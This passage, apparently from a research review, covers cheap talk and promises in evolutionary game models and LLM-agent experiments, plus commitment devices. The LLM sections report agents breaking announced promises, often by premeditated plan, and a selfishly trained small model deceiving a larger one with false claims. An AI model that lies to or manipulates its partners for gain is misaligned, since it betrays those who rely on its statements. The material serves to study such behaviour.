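| NDD | Unconditional defector | Defect | Defect | Makes none |

Conditional cooperators use the announcement as a handshake to recognize each other, and strategic defectors exploit it by imitating them. Unconditional cooperators are honest with everyone.

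In the game itself, a cooperator pays a cost to give its partner a larger benefit. The researchers rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. A lone defector then gets 1 + r and a lone cooperator −r, where

r = cost / (benefit − cost)

This r is the dilemma strength. At 0.02 the benefit is 51 times the cost, and at 0.2 six times. The 5, 3, 1, 0 game doesn't fit the scale exactly, but its gain from defecting corresponds to an r of 1 against a cooperator and 0.5 against a defector, so it is a much harsher dilemma than those in which the studies found high cooperation.

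Announcing an intention does not lower a strategy's payoff, but every strategy except ACC and NDD incurs a reasoning cost, meant to represent the effort of responding to signals or deceiving others. The strategic defector incurs it too, although it always defects and so doesn't need its partner's signal. The cost therefore partly penalizes lying, so these results may overstate how much cheap talk alone can promote cooperation.

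### Why networks help

*Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025) includes only four strategies: ACC, ACD, ADD and NDD. When any agent could meet and copy any other, talk failed to sustain cooperation unless earnings had little influence on copying. Strategic defectors took over if reasoning did not reduce earnings, and unconditional defectors took over if it did.

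The results were better on a 200 × 200 grid where agents played and copied only their four neighbours. There, conditional cooperators can form clusters, earn well from each other and displace unconditional defectors at the edges. Unconditional cooperators then displace the conditional ones, because they save the reasoning cost. Unconditional defectors exploit them in turn, which starts the cycle again. At a dilemma strength of 0.2, the surviving strategies depended on the reasoning cost:

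| Reasoning cost | Main strategies left |
|---|---|
| 0 | ADD |
| Low, up to about 0.14 | ACD, ADD, NDD |
| About 0.14 to 0.16 | All four |
| About 0.16 to 0.26 | ACC, ACD, NDD |
| About 0.27 and above | NDD |

In the last row, the reasoning cost has eliminated every strategy that uses announcements, so the row serves as a comparison without talk. Cooperation dies out there, so talk accounts for some of the cooperation in the middle rows. At a dilemma strength of 0.02, unconditional cooperators survive even when the reasoning cost is too high for the other strategies, because they form clusters that protect them without talk.

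In the first row, where reasoning had no cost, defection tended to dominate at any dilemma strength above 0.02, even on the grid. A network and free talk were therefore not enough in this model, and liars also had to face a cost. Ventura (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Language*, modelled senders and receivers with conflicting interests and found a related result. Signalling could evolve at a much lower signal cost when agents interacted locally.

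### What the other four strategies change

Song and colleagues expected that adding the missing strategies would complicate the dynamics without changing the main result. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by including all eight strategies. Talk still failed when agents mixed freely, but on the grid it worked in harsher dilemmas, with high cooperation up to a dilemma strength of about 0.3, compared with about 0.15 with four strategies. High cooperation also lasted up to a reasoning cost of about 0.25.

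Much of the difference comes from the suspicious cooperator, NDC, which never announces, defects against those who do and cooperates with those who stay silent. At a dilemma strength of 0.02 and a reasoning cost of 0.06, the population on the grid goes through a four-step cycle:

1. Conditional cooperators displace unconditional defectors. They earn 0.94 from each other, and the defectors earn nothing from anyone. A conditional cooperator with just one neighbour of its own kind and three defectors still earns 0.76 in total.
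2. Unconditional cooperators displace conditional ones, because they earn 1 per game instead of 0.94.
3. Suspicious cooperators earn 0.96 from each unconditional cooperator, which loses 0.02, and they also cooperate among themselves.
4. Unconditional defectors are silent too, so suspicious cooperators cooperate with them. The defectors earn 1.02 from each game, and the suspicious cooperators lose 0.08.

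The suspicious cooperator (NDC) is the conditional cooperator with the two signals swapped. Both cooperate only with partners that send the same signal as they do, which for NDC is silence. The four-strategy model effectively assumed that only an announcement could serve as a handshake. With all eight strategies, silence can become a second handshake after agents have learned to exploit the first, as in Wiseman and Yilankaya's cycle. If reasoning did not reduce payoffs, swapping the signals would leave the model unchanged, so nothing in it would make an announcement mean cooperation.

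The table gives the results for all eight strategies on the grid.

| Dilemma strength | Reasoning cost | Main strategies left | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | All except NCC | Sustained |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | ACC, ACD, NDC, NDD | Sustained |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | ACC, NDD | Sustained by clusters alone |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | Seven strategies | Higher than at a cost of 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | ACD, ADD, NDD | Low |
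| 0.2 | 0.18 | ACC, ACD, NDD | High |
| 0.2 | Above 0.25 | NDD | Collapsed |

In the harsher dilemma, a higher reasoning cost can increase cooperation. At a cost of 0.1, strategic defectors earn 1.1 from each conditional cooperator, which is enough for them to spread and make promises unreliable. At 0.18, they no longer earn enough to survive. At the lowest cost, paradoxical cooperators and conditional defectors also form partnerships, cooperating with each other but defecting against their own kind.

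Even with all eight strategies, the 5, 3, 1, 0 game lies outside the range of high cooperation. Abolhasani and colleagues still found partial cooperation in that game without a network. This may be because they used 100 signals, which would fit Santos and colleagues' result. But they also used weaker selection and a different mutation process, so the comparison doesn't show how much the number of signals mattered.

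### A little random exploration

If everyone defects, someone has to try a different strategy before cooperation can begin. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* varied how often agents pick one of eight strategies at random instead of copying. The simulations used 2,500 agents, with dilemma strengths and reasoning costs between 0 and 0.3. On grids, small-world networks and random networks, average cooperation peaked when agents explored in about one of every 1,000 updates.

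A population of unconditional defectors shows why a moderate rate works best. At a dilemma strength of 0.02 and a reasoning cost of 0.1, a lone conditional cooperator loses 0.4 points over its four games. A defecting neighbour that compares itself with it has only about a 2% chance of copying it. But two adjacent conditional cooperators earn 0.6 each, more than the defectors around them, and can start a cluster. The outcome then depends on the exploration rate:

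- At one update in 100,000, the population stayed stuck in defection.
- At one in 10,000, it went through large waves of cooperation separated by long periods of defection.
- At one in 1,000, new waves began sooner and still grew large.
- At one in 100 or more, random changes broke up the clusters before they could grow, and cooperation fluctuated around a middling level.

At the highest rates, average cooperation approaches 50% because agents choose at random, so an increase at those rates isn't evidence that announcing intentions promotes cooperation.

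Exploration made little difference when agents mixed freely. It also produced no clear peak when the dilemma strength was 0.2 or the reasoning cost was 0.3. On scale-free networks, where a few agents have very many neighbours, cooperation was already high and exploration reduced it. The best exploration rate may depend on population size. At the same rate, a population of 40,000, as in the other two studies, would produce 16 times as many random changes per step, so it would be less likely to stay stuck.

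### What carries over to reward-driven learners

Much the same payoffs favour cooperation among imitators and individual learners. Both do better in the stag hunt, where agents have no reason to exploit an established handshake. In *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information*, Skyrms (2002) found that costless signals change the basins of attraction in stag hunts, as an announcement phase would need to do. Something like the imitators' cycle of new signals, exploitation and replacement probably also explains cooperation among Alexander's reinforcement learners, which could invent signals too.

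However, imitators and reward-driven learners make different comparisons. Conditional cooperators spread by imitation because they earn 3 from each other while defectors earn 1. A Q-learner in the same group compares its own moves and finds that, after a partner's promise, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. It can discover this by trying the other move once, which takes about 20 rounds on average if it departs from its preferred move 5% of the time. An imitating population has to wait for an agent with the right combination of signal and response to appear. The cycle is therefore more relevant when a designer selects and copies whole agents, as Wang, Hughes and colleagues did in their simulated evolution of motives.

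Local interaction also seems to help less when agents don't copy their neighbours. Alexander's learners played only with their network neighbours, but signals alone barely helped them. They learned their signals and responses separately, much like the agents in the simplified model where Abolhasani and colleagues found that cooperation disappears.

The best exploration rate doesn't carry over directly either. An ε-greedy learner departs from its usual behaviour for one move, while an exploring imitator adopts a complete strategy and keeps it until it copies or explores again. Two neighbouring conditional cooperators therefore have time to benefit from each other, whereas two Q-learners would have to experiment in the same round to do so.

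None of the three announcement studies shut off announcements. Without them, each agent would follow its strategy's response to silence. Conditional cooperators would immediately defect, even against each other, while suspicious cooperators would start cooperating with everyone. The population would then face an ordinary dilemma on a network. Clusters of cooperators could survive at a dilemma strength of 0.02, where they don't need announcements, but at 0.2 cooperation would probably collapse.

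## Promises made and broken by language-model agents

A language model trained on human text can write "I will cooperate" in its first game and interpret the same words from its partner, whereas Q-learners must first build a code out of meaningless symbols. Its training text also includes many accounts of people keeping and breaking their word, and probably many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

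In most experiments, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. An agent changes its behaviour between rounds only because its prompt contains a growing record of moves, payoffs and messages. A new conversation starts with an empty record. Such experiments can test whether talk helps within a conversation, but not whether the effect would last if the agents learned from reward.

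### Cheap talk between small models

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, paired copies of four small open models in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt, chicken and Harmony, in which cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Each game arranged the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 differently. Each pair played ten rounds under one of six framings, such as business or international relations. The prompts gave the payoffs but not the name of the game or the number of rounds. In half of the 19,200 pairs, each agent wrote one non-binding sentence before every move and saw its partner's sentence only after writing its own. The other pairs exchanged no messages.

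"Stabilizes" here means that agents change their move less often from one round to the next, so an agent that always defects is perfectly stable. Agents changed their move 18.9% of the time with messages and 63.8% without. The reduction was statistically significant in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing. Messages made agents less stable in five combinations, all with social or team framings.

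Cooperation also rose. The table gives the percentage of moves that were cooperative.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma: silent | Prisoner's Dilemma: messages | Stag hunt: silent | Stag hunt: messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44 | 91 | 48 | 92 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48 | 76 | 57 | 86 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70 | 80 | 87 | 86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72 | 82 | 91 | 92 |
| Average | 59 | 82 | 71 | 89 |

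In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents cooperated in 42% of rounds without messages and 72% with them, and average earnings rose from 2.34 to 2.74 points a round.

Without messages, 92% of Qwen agents and 83% of Granite agents changed their move after every round across the four games, even in Harmony, where defecting is never the better move. Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency to avoid repeating the last answer could produce this pattern. Much of the rise in cooperation may therefore come from messages breaking that habit. On average, messages raised cooperation by 19 points in Harmony, where players need no reassurance, and by 23 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

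Falcon and Gemma alternated much less, so their results are better evidence about promises. Messages raised their cooperation by about 10 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and made no clear difference in the stag hunt. The games were repeated, so cooperation could be stable in both, and the result need not contradict cheap-talk theory, which might seem to predict a larger effect in the stag hunt. In this stag hunt, cooperating is also the better choice whenever a player thinks the other is more than one-third likely to cooperate, and both models already cooperated about nine times in ten.

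In a follow-up, the researchers replayed recorded games, changed only the latest message, and calculated how likely the model was to change its move between rounds. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered this chance by 13 percentage points compared with no message, while a few unrelated sentences about grass and the sky lowered it by 7 points. For Falcon, the real message and the unrelated text had about the same effect. For Gemma and Granite, deleting the message made almost no difference.

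In three of the four models, the latest message contributed little to stability, so the record of earlier rounds may have been enough to keep behaviour steady. This is only a weak hint about what might happen if the agents could no longer send messages, because the replay measured changes of move rather than cooperation and didn't let the agents continue without messages.

### One word against a course of lessons

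The clearest success for cheap talk comes from a four-player stag hunt. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let each agent send a single word before moving. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% in groups of four different models, and from 52.2% to 100% in groups made up of two pairs of related models.

A larger group makes a stag hunt riskier. If the hunt needs all four players, an agent that gives each of the others an 80% chance of joining can expect all three to join only 51% of the time. A one-word message from each player can remove most of that doubt.

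Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach cooperation through a curriculum, a planned series of games. Agents played a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, then a four-player version and then a public goods game, each lasting three rounds. The final test was a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. After each stage, another model read the record and wrote a strategic lesson. This lesson went into the agents' prompts for the next stage, while the weights stayed the same.

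| Preparation for the final game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| The short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| All the games in random order | 182.0 |
| All the games in the planned order | 153.6 |
| All the games in the planned order, with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full curriculum reduced payoffs by 27%. Agents had good reason to defect in the early games, which lasted only three rounds, but they then applied the lessons from those games to a longer one where cooperation had better prospects. One agent decided to defect in the first round because it expected everyone else to. The researchers found this kind of pessimism in 62% of the reasoning they examined from the full curriculum, and in less than 5% when they replaced the strategic lessons with neutral advice, such as to consider the options carefully.

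Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that the content of the lessons caused the harm, rather than the sequence of games. The comparison supports them, but it is puzzling that agents with neutral lessons also earned 19% more than agents with no preparation. If only the lessons carried over between stages, these two groups differed only by bland advice. Either such text has a large effect on these models, or results vary considerably between batches of runs.

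The curriculum shows that a written record can do lasting harm. An announcement phase could backfire in the same way if agents broke many promises during it and then learned from the record to expect betrayal.

Messages also had mixed effects in the game with punishment. When the group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, contributions rose from 55% to 100%, and payoffs rose slightly. But when four players share the pot equally, that multiplier returns each player's full contribution, so a player loses nothing by contributing and the game is no longer a dilemma.

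### Plans, promises and actions

#### Promises that the researchers assigned

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether nine models would keep a promise in six one-shot games. The prompt told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move. The tests covered every possible combination of announcements for groups of three to five players. On average, the models departed from their announcement in 56.6% of cases, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

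This figure is weak evidence of how often models choose to deceive, because the models didn't choose their announcements and the prompts told them to maximise their own payout. In the public goods game, a player can announce any contribution from 0 to 5 tokens but earns most by contributing nothing. A purely selfish player who ignores the announcements would therefore break five of the six possible ones.

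Models broke their promises in 72.9% of cases where doing so could help them without hurting the group, compared with 38.4% of cases where it could help them at the group's expense. This suggests that possible harm to the group made the models less likely to break a promise, although the two kinds of opportunity arise largely in different games.

A separate model scored the explanations for 20,428 broken promises on how much awareness of breaking a promise each seemed to show. For most of the nine models, the majority of explanations showed little or none. Shi and colleagues see this as a sign that the models pursue payoffs without reflection. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model might well leave out something it had taken into account.

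#### Promises that the agents chose

A second study by largely the same team, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let agents make their own promises. Groups of five played the same types of game for ten rounds, using GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6. Each round had four steps:

1. Each agent privately wrote down the move it planned, what it would announce and how it would react to the others.
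2. The agents made their announcements in turn, and each could read the earlier ones.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements, along with its own private plan, and chose its move.
4. After seeing the results, each agent rated how far it trusted the others, and these ratings went into its next planning prompt.

An agent broke its promise if its move differed from its announcement. The break counted as premeditated if the announcement had also differed from the agent's private plan. In the groups that broke the most promises, more than 90% of breaks were premeditated. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone suffers unless one player accepts a loss. Only 4.5% of its breaks there were premeditated, so it seems to have changed its plan after reading the announcements.

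The private plan is strong evidence that these agents didn't simply forget their promises. However, the planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues caution that the written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

Lying persisted in some games and faded in others. The table shows the percentage of announcements that agents broke in groups where every agent used the same model.

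| Game | Model | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 90–100 | 90–100 |
| Diner's Dilemma | Claude-Opus-4.6 | 100 | 6 in the second, then 12–28 |
| Public goods | GPT-5.2 | 97–100 | 1 in the ninth |
| Public goods | Llama-4-Maverick | 83–91 | 83–91 |
| Weakest Link | GPT-5.2 | 57 | 11 in the tenth |
| Weakest Link | Claude-Opus-4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 10 | 33–38 from the fifth |

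Weakest Link resembles a stag hunt with many players. The reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so each player wants to match the others. As the theory predicts, promises in this game were honest from the start or became more honest with experience.

The Diner's Dilemma is a Prisoner's Dilemma for five players who split a restaurant bill equally. Each player orders either a cheap or an expensive dish. Each earns 3 points if all order cheap dishes and 2 if all order expensive ones. If only one orders an expensive dish, that player earns 6.8 and the others earn 1.8 each.

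GPT-5.2 agents promised to order cheap dishes, ordered expensive ones and earned 2.00 each, the same as they would have earned by announcing their plans honestly. Llama agents broke their promises just as often but earned 2.99, because they announced expensive dishes and then ordered cheap ones. A high rate of broken promises can therefore occur with either defection or almost complete cooperation.

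When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents, promises became honest but cooperation did not increase. In the first round, nearly all of the agents promised to order a cheap dish and then ordered an expensive one. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced that they would order expensive dishes. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, but they still earned exactly 2 points each in every round. They had learned to predict defection accurately. This could look like a success in an experiment that measured only honesty or trust.

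Agents that lied did outscore a more cooperative partner. A single Llama agent earned 0.82 points a round among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues think Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as cheap talk.

The averages suggest this explanation is incomplete. They match what would happen if the others always ordered expensive dishes and Llama ordered a cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. With four other Llamas, it ordered cheap dishes nearly every time, even though they had announced expensive ones. Llama may have been responding partly to what the others did, or it may simply tend to start by cooperating.

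*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar mix of benefits and risks in a game about sustainability. Agents that declared their future intentions could anticipate one another better, which improved the group's results. Agents could also use the declarations to manipulate their neighbours, but they almost never used backstabbing, which the study treats as the worst kind of lie.

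### People playing against GPT-5.2

In an experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, one conversation raised people's cooperation from 49% to 84%. Without any conversation, the chatbot, GPT-5.2, cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of games, while people did so in 50% to 65%. Cooperation broke down in 64% of these games, and the person nearly always defected first. With a conversation before the first round, it broke down in 27%. Talk therefore worked mainly by changing what people did, since the chatbot already tended to cooperate.

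People's strategies also changed. Anwar and Georgalos estimated that 40% of people always defected when they couldn't talk, and almost none did when they could. In another group, where people played each other and could chat before every round, both players cooperated in 69% of rounds, compared with 83% when people could chat as often with the chatbot. People playing each other were most likely to use tit-for-tat, while people playing the chatbot were most likely to cooperate unconditionally.

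These estimates are uncertain because the strategies differ only after someone has defected, and just 16% or so of rounds in the chatbot games with conversation came after a defection. The difference in behaviour could still matter if people met a chatbot trained to maximise its own earnings, since unconditional cooperators are easy to exploit.

The free conversation may have helped because it let the chatbot explain its whole strategy. The rules it stated were nearly always forms of reciprocity, and its moves generally matched them. Other agents don't necessarily use messages so well. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) finds that communication helped both people and language models, but the models still performed worse, and neither group naturally used messages to form and check shared commitments.

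### Why the findings disagree

GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its promises in the Diner's Dilemma but was a reliable partner for people in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs explain part of the difference. If everyone plays grim trigger, cooperation in the Diner's Dilemma is stable only when a point next round is worth at least 0.79 of a point now:

(6.8 − 3) / (6.8 − 2) = 0.79

In the game with people, the corresponding figure is 0.35, and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so the temptation to defect was much weaker. The chatbot also had one partner instead of four and could hold a real conversation. In the Diner's Dilemma, the prompts told agents to maximise their outcome and to plan privately before announcing anything.

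The prompt can also change how a model plays nearly the same game. Gemma 2 9B cooperated in 72% of moves in Lorè and colleagues' silent Prisoner's Dilemma, but its median cooperation rate was 10% in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (Ong, Lye and colleagues, 2025). Lorè and colleagues hid the name of the game and called the moves A and B. Ong and colleagues named the game, called the moves "cooperate" and "defect", expressed the payoffs as years in prison and asked the model to reason before answering. A model that recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma may repeat the textbook argument for defecting, but the experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

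It also matters whether players know when the game will end. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that cooperation among language-model agents collapsed in the last rounds of ten-round games, as the agents moved together towards defection. Lorè and colleagues didn't tell their agents when play would end, and the people and chatbots knew only the chance of another round. Announcements could therefore look more effective in these experiments than they would if everyone knew which round was the last.

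Models can behave differently even when the game and prompt are the same. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama agents cooperated almost completely, while GPT agents defected. An average across models can hide such differences, and one model's record poorly predicts what will happen when it plays with another.

### Training the weights by reward

Experiments that train a model's weights come closest to the main question, because they can change the model's behaviour in later conversations too. But none appears to have included an announcement phase.

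In the coin game that Piche and colleagues used, each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand makes each coin worth 10 instead of 1. Selfishly trained pairs were honest about their hands, but each player asked for all the coins whatever the other said, so a lie would have gained them little.

The result differed when the researchers trained a small model against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model with fixed weights. The larger model adjusted its proposals to the messages it received, and after about 50 training steps the small model began to exploit the larger one. In some conversations, the small model claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, and the larger model accepted this. Selfish training can therefore produce honesty or deception, depending on whether the partner responds to the messages it receives.

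Bargaining experiments support the same conclusion. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained buyers and sellers to raise their own earnings. Training made agents in either role bargain harder and less honestly, without any reward for deception. When both sides trained together, their combined welfare fell.

Training can also improve agents' understanding of messages more than their ability to send useful ones. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), trained agents became particularly good at working out hidden roles from discussion and predicting others' decisions. In separate tests, they learned to steer other players' votes when the reward explicitly covered that effect. Like the earlier findings about rewards for influence, this suggests that agents may need a separate incentive to learn to send useful messages.

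#### A training rule that rewards reciprocity

Piche and colleagues did obtain cooperation by changing the training rule. Their method, Advantage Alignment, uses each player's advantage, which is how much better things turn out after a move than they would on average. Ordinary training strengthens a move in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

own advantage now + βγ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (partner's advantage now)

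Here β sets the strength of the new term. Suppose βγ is 0.5, and a generous move gives the agent an advantage of −0.6 and its partner an advantage of 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the total is −0.6 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.4, so training makes generosity more likely. If they add up to −2, the total is −1.6, so training makes generosity less likely. The agent learns to help its partner when the game has gone well for the agent and to withhold help when it has gone badly.

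In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 2.96 points a round with each other, compared with 1.00 without the added term. In the coin game, they earned 41.3 instead of 29.0. They were also harder to exploit than agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards. Against a selfish agent in the coin game, the summed-reward agents earned 17.5 points while their opponent earned 50.6. The Advantage Alignment agents earned 26.2 while their opponent earned 30.0.

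A new agent trained selfishly against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. As with the Reciprocator, an ordinary learner needed no added motive to cooperate once its partner reciprocated. The method isn't fully reliable, since two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and it needs information about the other agent's rewards during training.

These results provide less evidence about the value of messages, because the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma had no message channel and the researchers didn't test the coin game without one.

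#### Changing a model's dispositions

Ong and colleagues changed a model's behaviour without training it on rewards. They found directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to personality traits, and strengthened or weakened them as it played. In one test, the model saw its opponent's stated intention, announced "cooperate" or "defect", and then moved. Without any adjustment, its move contradicted its announcement in a median of 70% of cases. Strengthening agreeableness reduced this to between 0% and 10%, depending on the opponent, and strengthening conscientiousness reduced it to between 10% and 20%.

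Two players adjusted to be more agreeable served 60% fewer years in prison between them than two unadjusted players. But agreeable models cooperated more often even with an opponent that always defected, and they tended to do badly for themselves. This disposition resembles unconditional kindness more than a dislike of breaking promises. All the games between two adjusted models included messages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their announcements from that of their greater willingness to cooperate.

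## Turning stated intentions into binding commitments

The language-model agents promised to order cheap dishes and then ordered expensive ones, which they could do because nothing enforced their promises. A commitment device would enforce them, either by making the promised move for the agents or by changing what they earn if they break the promise. Comparing the same promise with and without a device shows the effect of the promise alone and how much enforcement adds.

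### When a promise binds

Suppose two players, A and B, can each either promise to cooperate or stay silent before a single round of the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Any player who is free to choose in that round defects. The table gives their payoffs under three rules.

| Who promises | Promises don't bind | A promise always binds its maker | Promises bind only if both promise |
|---|---|---|---|
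| Both | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only A | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Only B | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If a promise to cooperate is always binding, the players face the same Prisoner's Dilemma one step earlier. A player who stays silent earns 5 instead of 3 when the other promises, and 1 instead of 0 when the other is silent, so both stay silent and defect.

If promises bind only when both players make them, a player earns 3 by promising instead of 1 by staying silent when the other player promises, and 1 either way when the other is silent. Mutual silence is still an equilibrium, because a lone promise changes nothing, but promising is the better choice if there is any chance that the other player will promise.

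This rule also makes cooperation much easier to learn. Take two memoryless Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.75 that always defect when they are free to. Suppose both have settled on promising, and value promising at 3 and silence at 1. If one tries silence, both earn 1, and the other's estimate for promising falls to 1.5. This is still above its estimate for silence, so it keeps promising. In the first worked example, by contrast, a single experiment ended cooperation. If the learners start from mutual silence, a lone promise earns 1, the same as silence, and the first time both promise, their estimates for promising rise from 1 to 2.5.

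*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) also distinguishes conditional commitments, which are sufficient to overcome the Prisoner's Dilemma, from unconditional ones, which are not. It adds that conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct, and that most of those in human society probably need the consent of several parties.

In this one-shot game, enforcement alone produces cooperation. The players don't need to read each other's promises, as long as the device receives them. In the stag hunt, a promise the listener believes is enough to produce cooperation, and enforcement matters only if the listener doubts the promise.

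### A leader that commits to its next move

An unconditional commitment can still help in games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022), two learners take turns as leader. The leader announces its next move and must then play it. In the cooperative version, the follower updates its behaviour towards a good reply to that move before choosing its own. Each agent uses the same policy for leading and following, which limits how far it can exploit the other. In the self-interested version, each agent learns one policy for leading and a separate reply to every possible announcement.

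The researchers tested these protocols on five games in which every payoff has two parts. One player preferred extreme combinations of the two, and the other preferred balanced ones. Announcements helped cooperative agents settle faster, while self-interested agents could cycle through several policies. When leaders could choose whether to announce, both kinds of agent learned to do so in some games.

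None of the five games was a Prisoner's Dilemma, where this protocol would fail to produce cooperation. In that game, a leader that commits to cooperating earns 0 because the follower defects, so the leader would learn to commit to defecting. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, a leader that commits to cooperating earns 4 because the follower does best by cooperating too. Aumann's objection no longer applies, since the leader can't announce one move and make another.

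### Learning which agreements to make

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained agents to use a conditional device. Each round has three steps:

1. Each agent proposes a move for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
3. If all agents commit, the device carries out the proposed moves. If any agent refuses, all of them choose freely.

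The agents learn what to propose, when to commit and how to act without an agreement. For a given set of proposals,

expected reward = p(all commit) × value of the proposed moves + (1 − p(all commit)) × value of acting freely

Suppose B proposes cooperation, then commits with probability 0.8 if A also proposes cooperation but only 0.1 if A proposes defection. A always commits, and both defect if they reach no agreement. On average, A earns 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 by proposing cooperation and 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 by proposing defection.

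An independent learner has to discover this difference by trial and error. Zhu and colleagues' method, differentiable commitment learning, instead calculates how a small change in A's proposals would change B's chance of committing, and how that would affect A's reward. The gradient that updates A's proposals therefore passes through B's decision, which requires access to B's policy or an estimate of it.

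An optional term penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting freely. Zhu and colleagues argue that this doesn't sacrifice self-interest, because agents can still refuse any agreement. But the term makes an agent's proposals depend on what others would earn, so agents trained with it are not purely self-interested learners.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 and mutual defection gave each −2, both agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it. They also learned to reject agreements in which they would cooperate and their partner would defect, so a partner that always proposed defection could not exploit them. When each agent had to estimate the other's policy, learning was less steady but still ended in cooperation.

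The other methods did worse. Independent learners soon defected, as did learners that could agree on payments to each other. Learners that could hand their decision to a mediator came second when the mediator only maximised total reward. When the mediator also had to respect each agent's incentives, the learners settled on neither cooperation nor defection.

The researchers also tried longer and larger games:

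- In a game on a line of squares, two agents gained by advancing towards each other's starting point but did better if both held back. Only agents with the commitment device learned to hold back.
- In another game, both players earn 0 if they make the same move, and otherwise one earns 2 and the other loses 1. No agreement about a single round can benefit both. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns, which earns each an average of half a point per round.
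- In public goods games with 2, 3, 5 and 10 players, agents trained with the extra term accepted more than 99% of joint proposals, and most learned to contribute.

### Payments and tokens

A binding payment changes what each move earns but, unlike a promise, doesn't restrict what a player can do. Suppose a contract makes anyone who defects against a cooperator give that cooperator x points. Exploiting a cooperator then earns 5 − x, and being exploited earns x. If x is above 2, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, and neither player owes anything when both cooperate.

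Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) proved in *Get It in Writing* that a rich enough choice of contracts can make every equilibrium maximise the group's total reward, provided agents can observe the full state of the game and their plans remain best replies at every point in the game. Their training method was the payment method that failed in Zhu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma. Zhu and colleagues attribute that failure to the lack of a suitable set of contracts and hand-written rules, so it isn't evidence that contracts can't work.

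It matters who can write the contract. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, let a leader commit both to a move and to payments. To get the follower to make a particular move, the leader must pay

payment = follower's best payoff against the leader's move − follower's payoff from the desired move

In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, a leader that commits to cooperating must pay 5 − 3 = 2 for the follower's cooperation, which leaves the leader with 1. A leader that commits to defecting must pay only 1 − 0 = 1, which leaves it with 4 and the follower with 1. A selfish leader therefore defects and pays the follower to cooperate. Their total rises from 2 under mutual defection to 5, but is still less than the 6 they would earn by both cooperating.

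#### Acknowledgement tokens

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gave agents a way to reward and penalise one another after each move. The method, MATE, has two steps:

1. **Request.** An agent whose situation is at least as good as it expected sends a token worth x to its neighbours, as a kind of thanks.
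2. **Response.** Each neighbour checks whether its own reward plus the token is at least as good as it expected. If so, it sends back +x, and if not, −x.

Each agent then learns from

reward = game reward + largest request received + lowest response received

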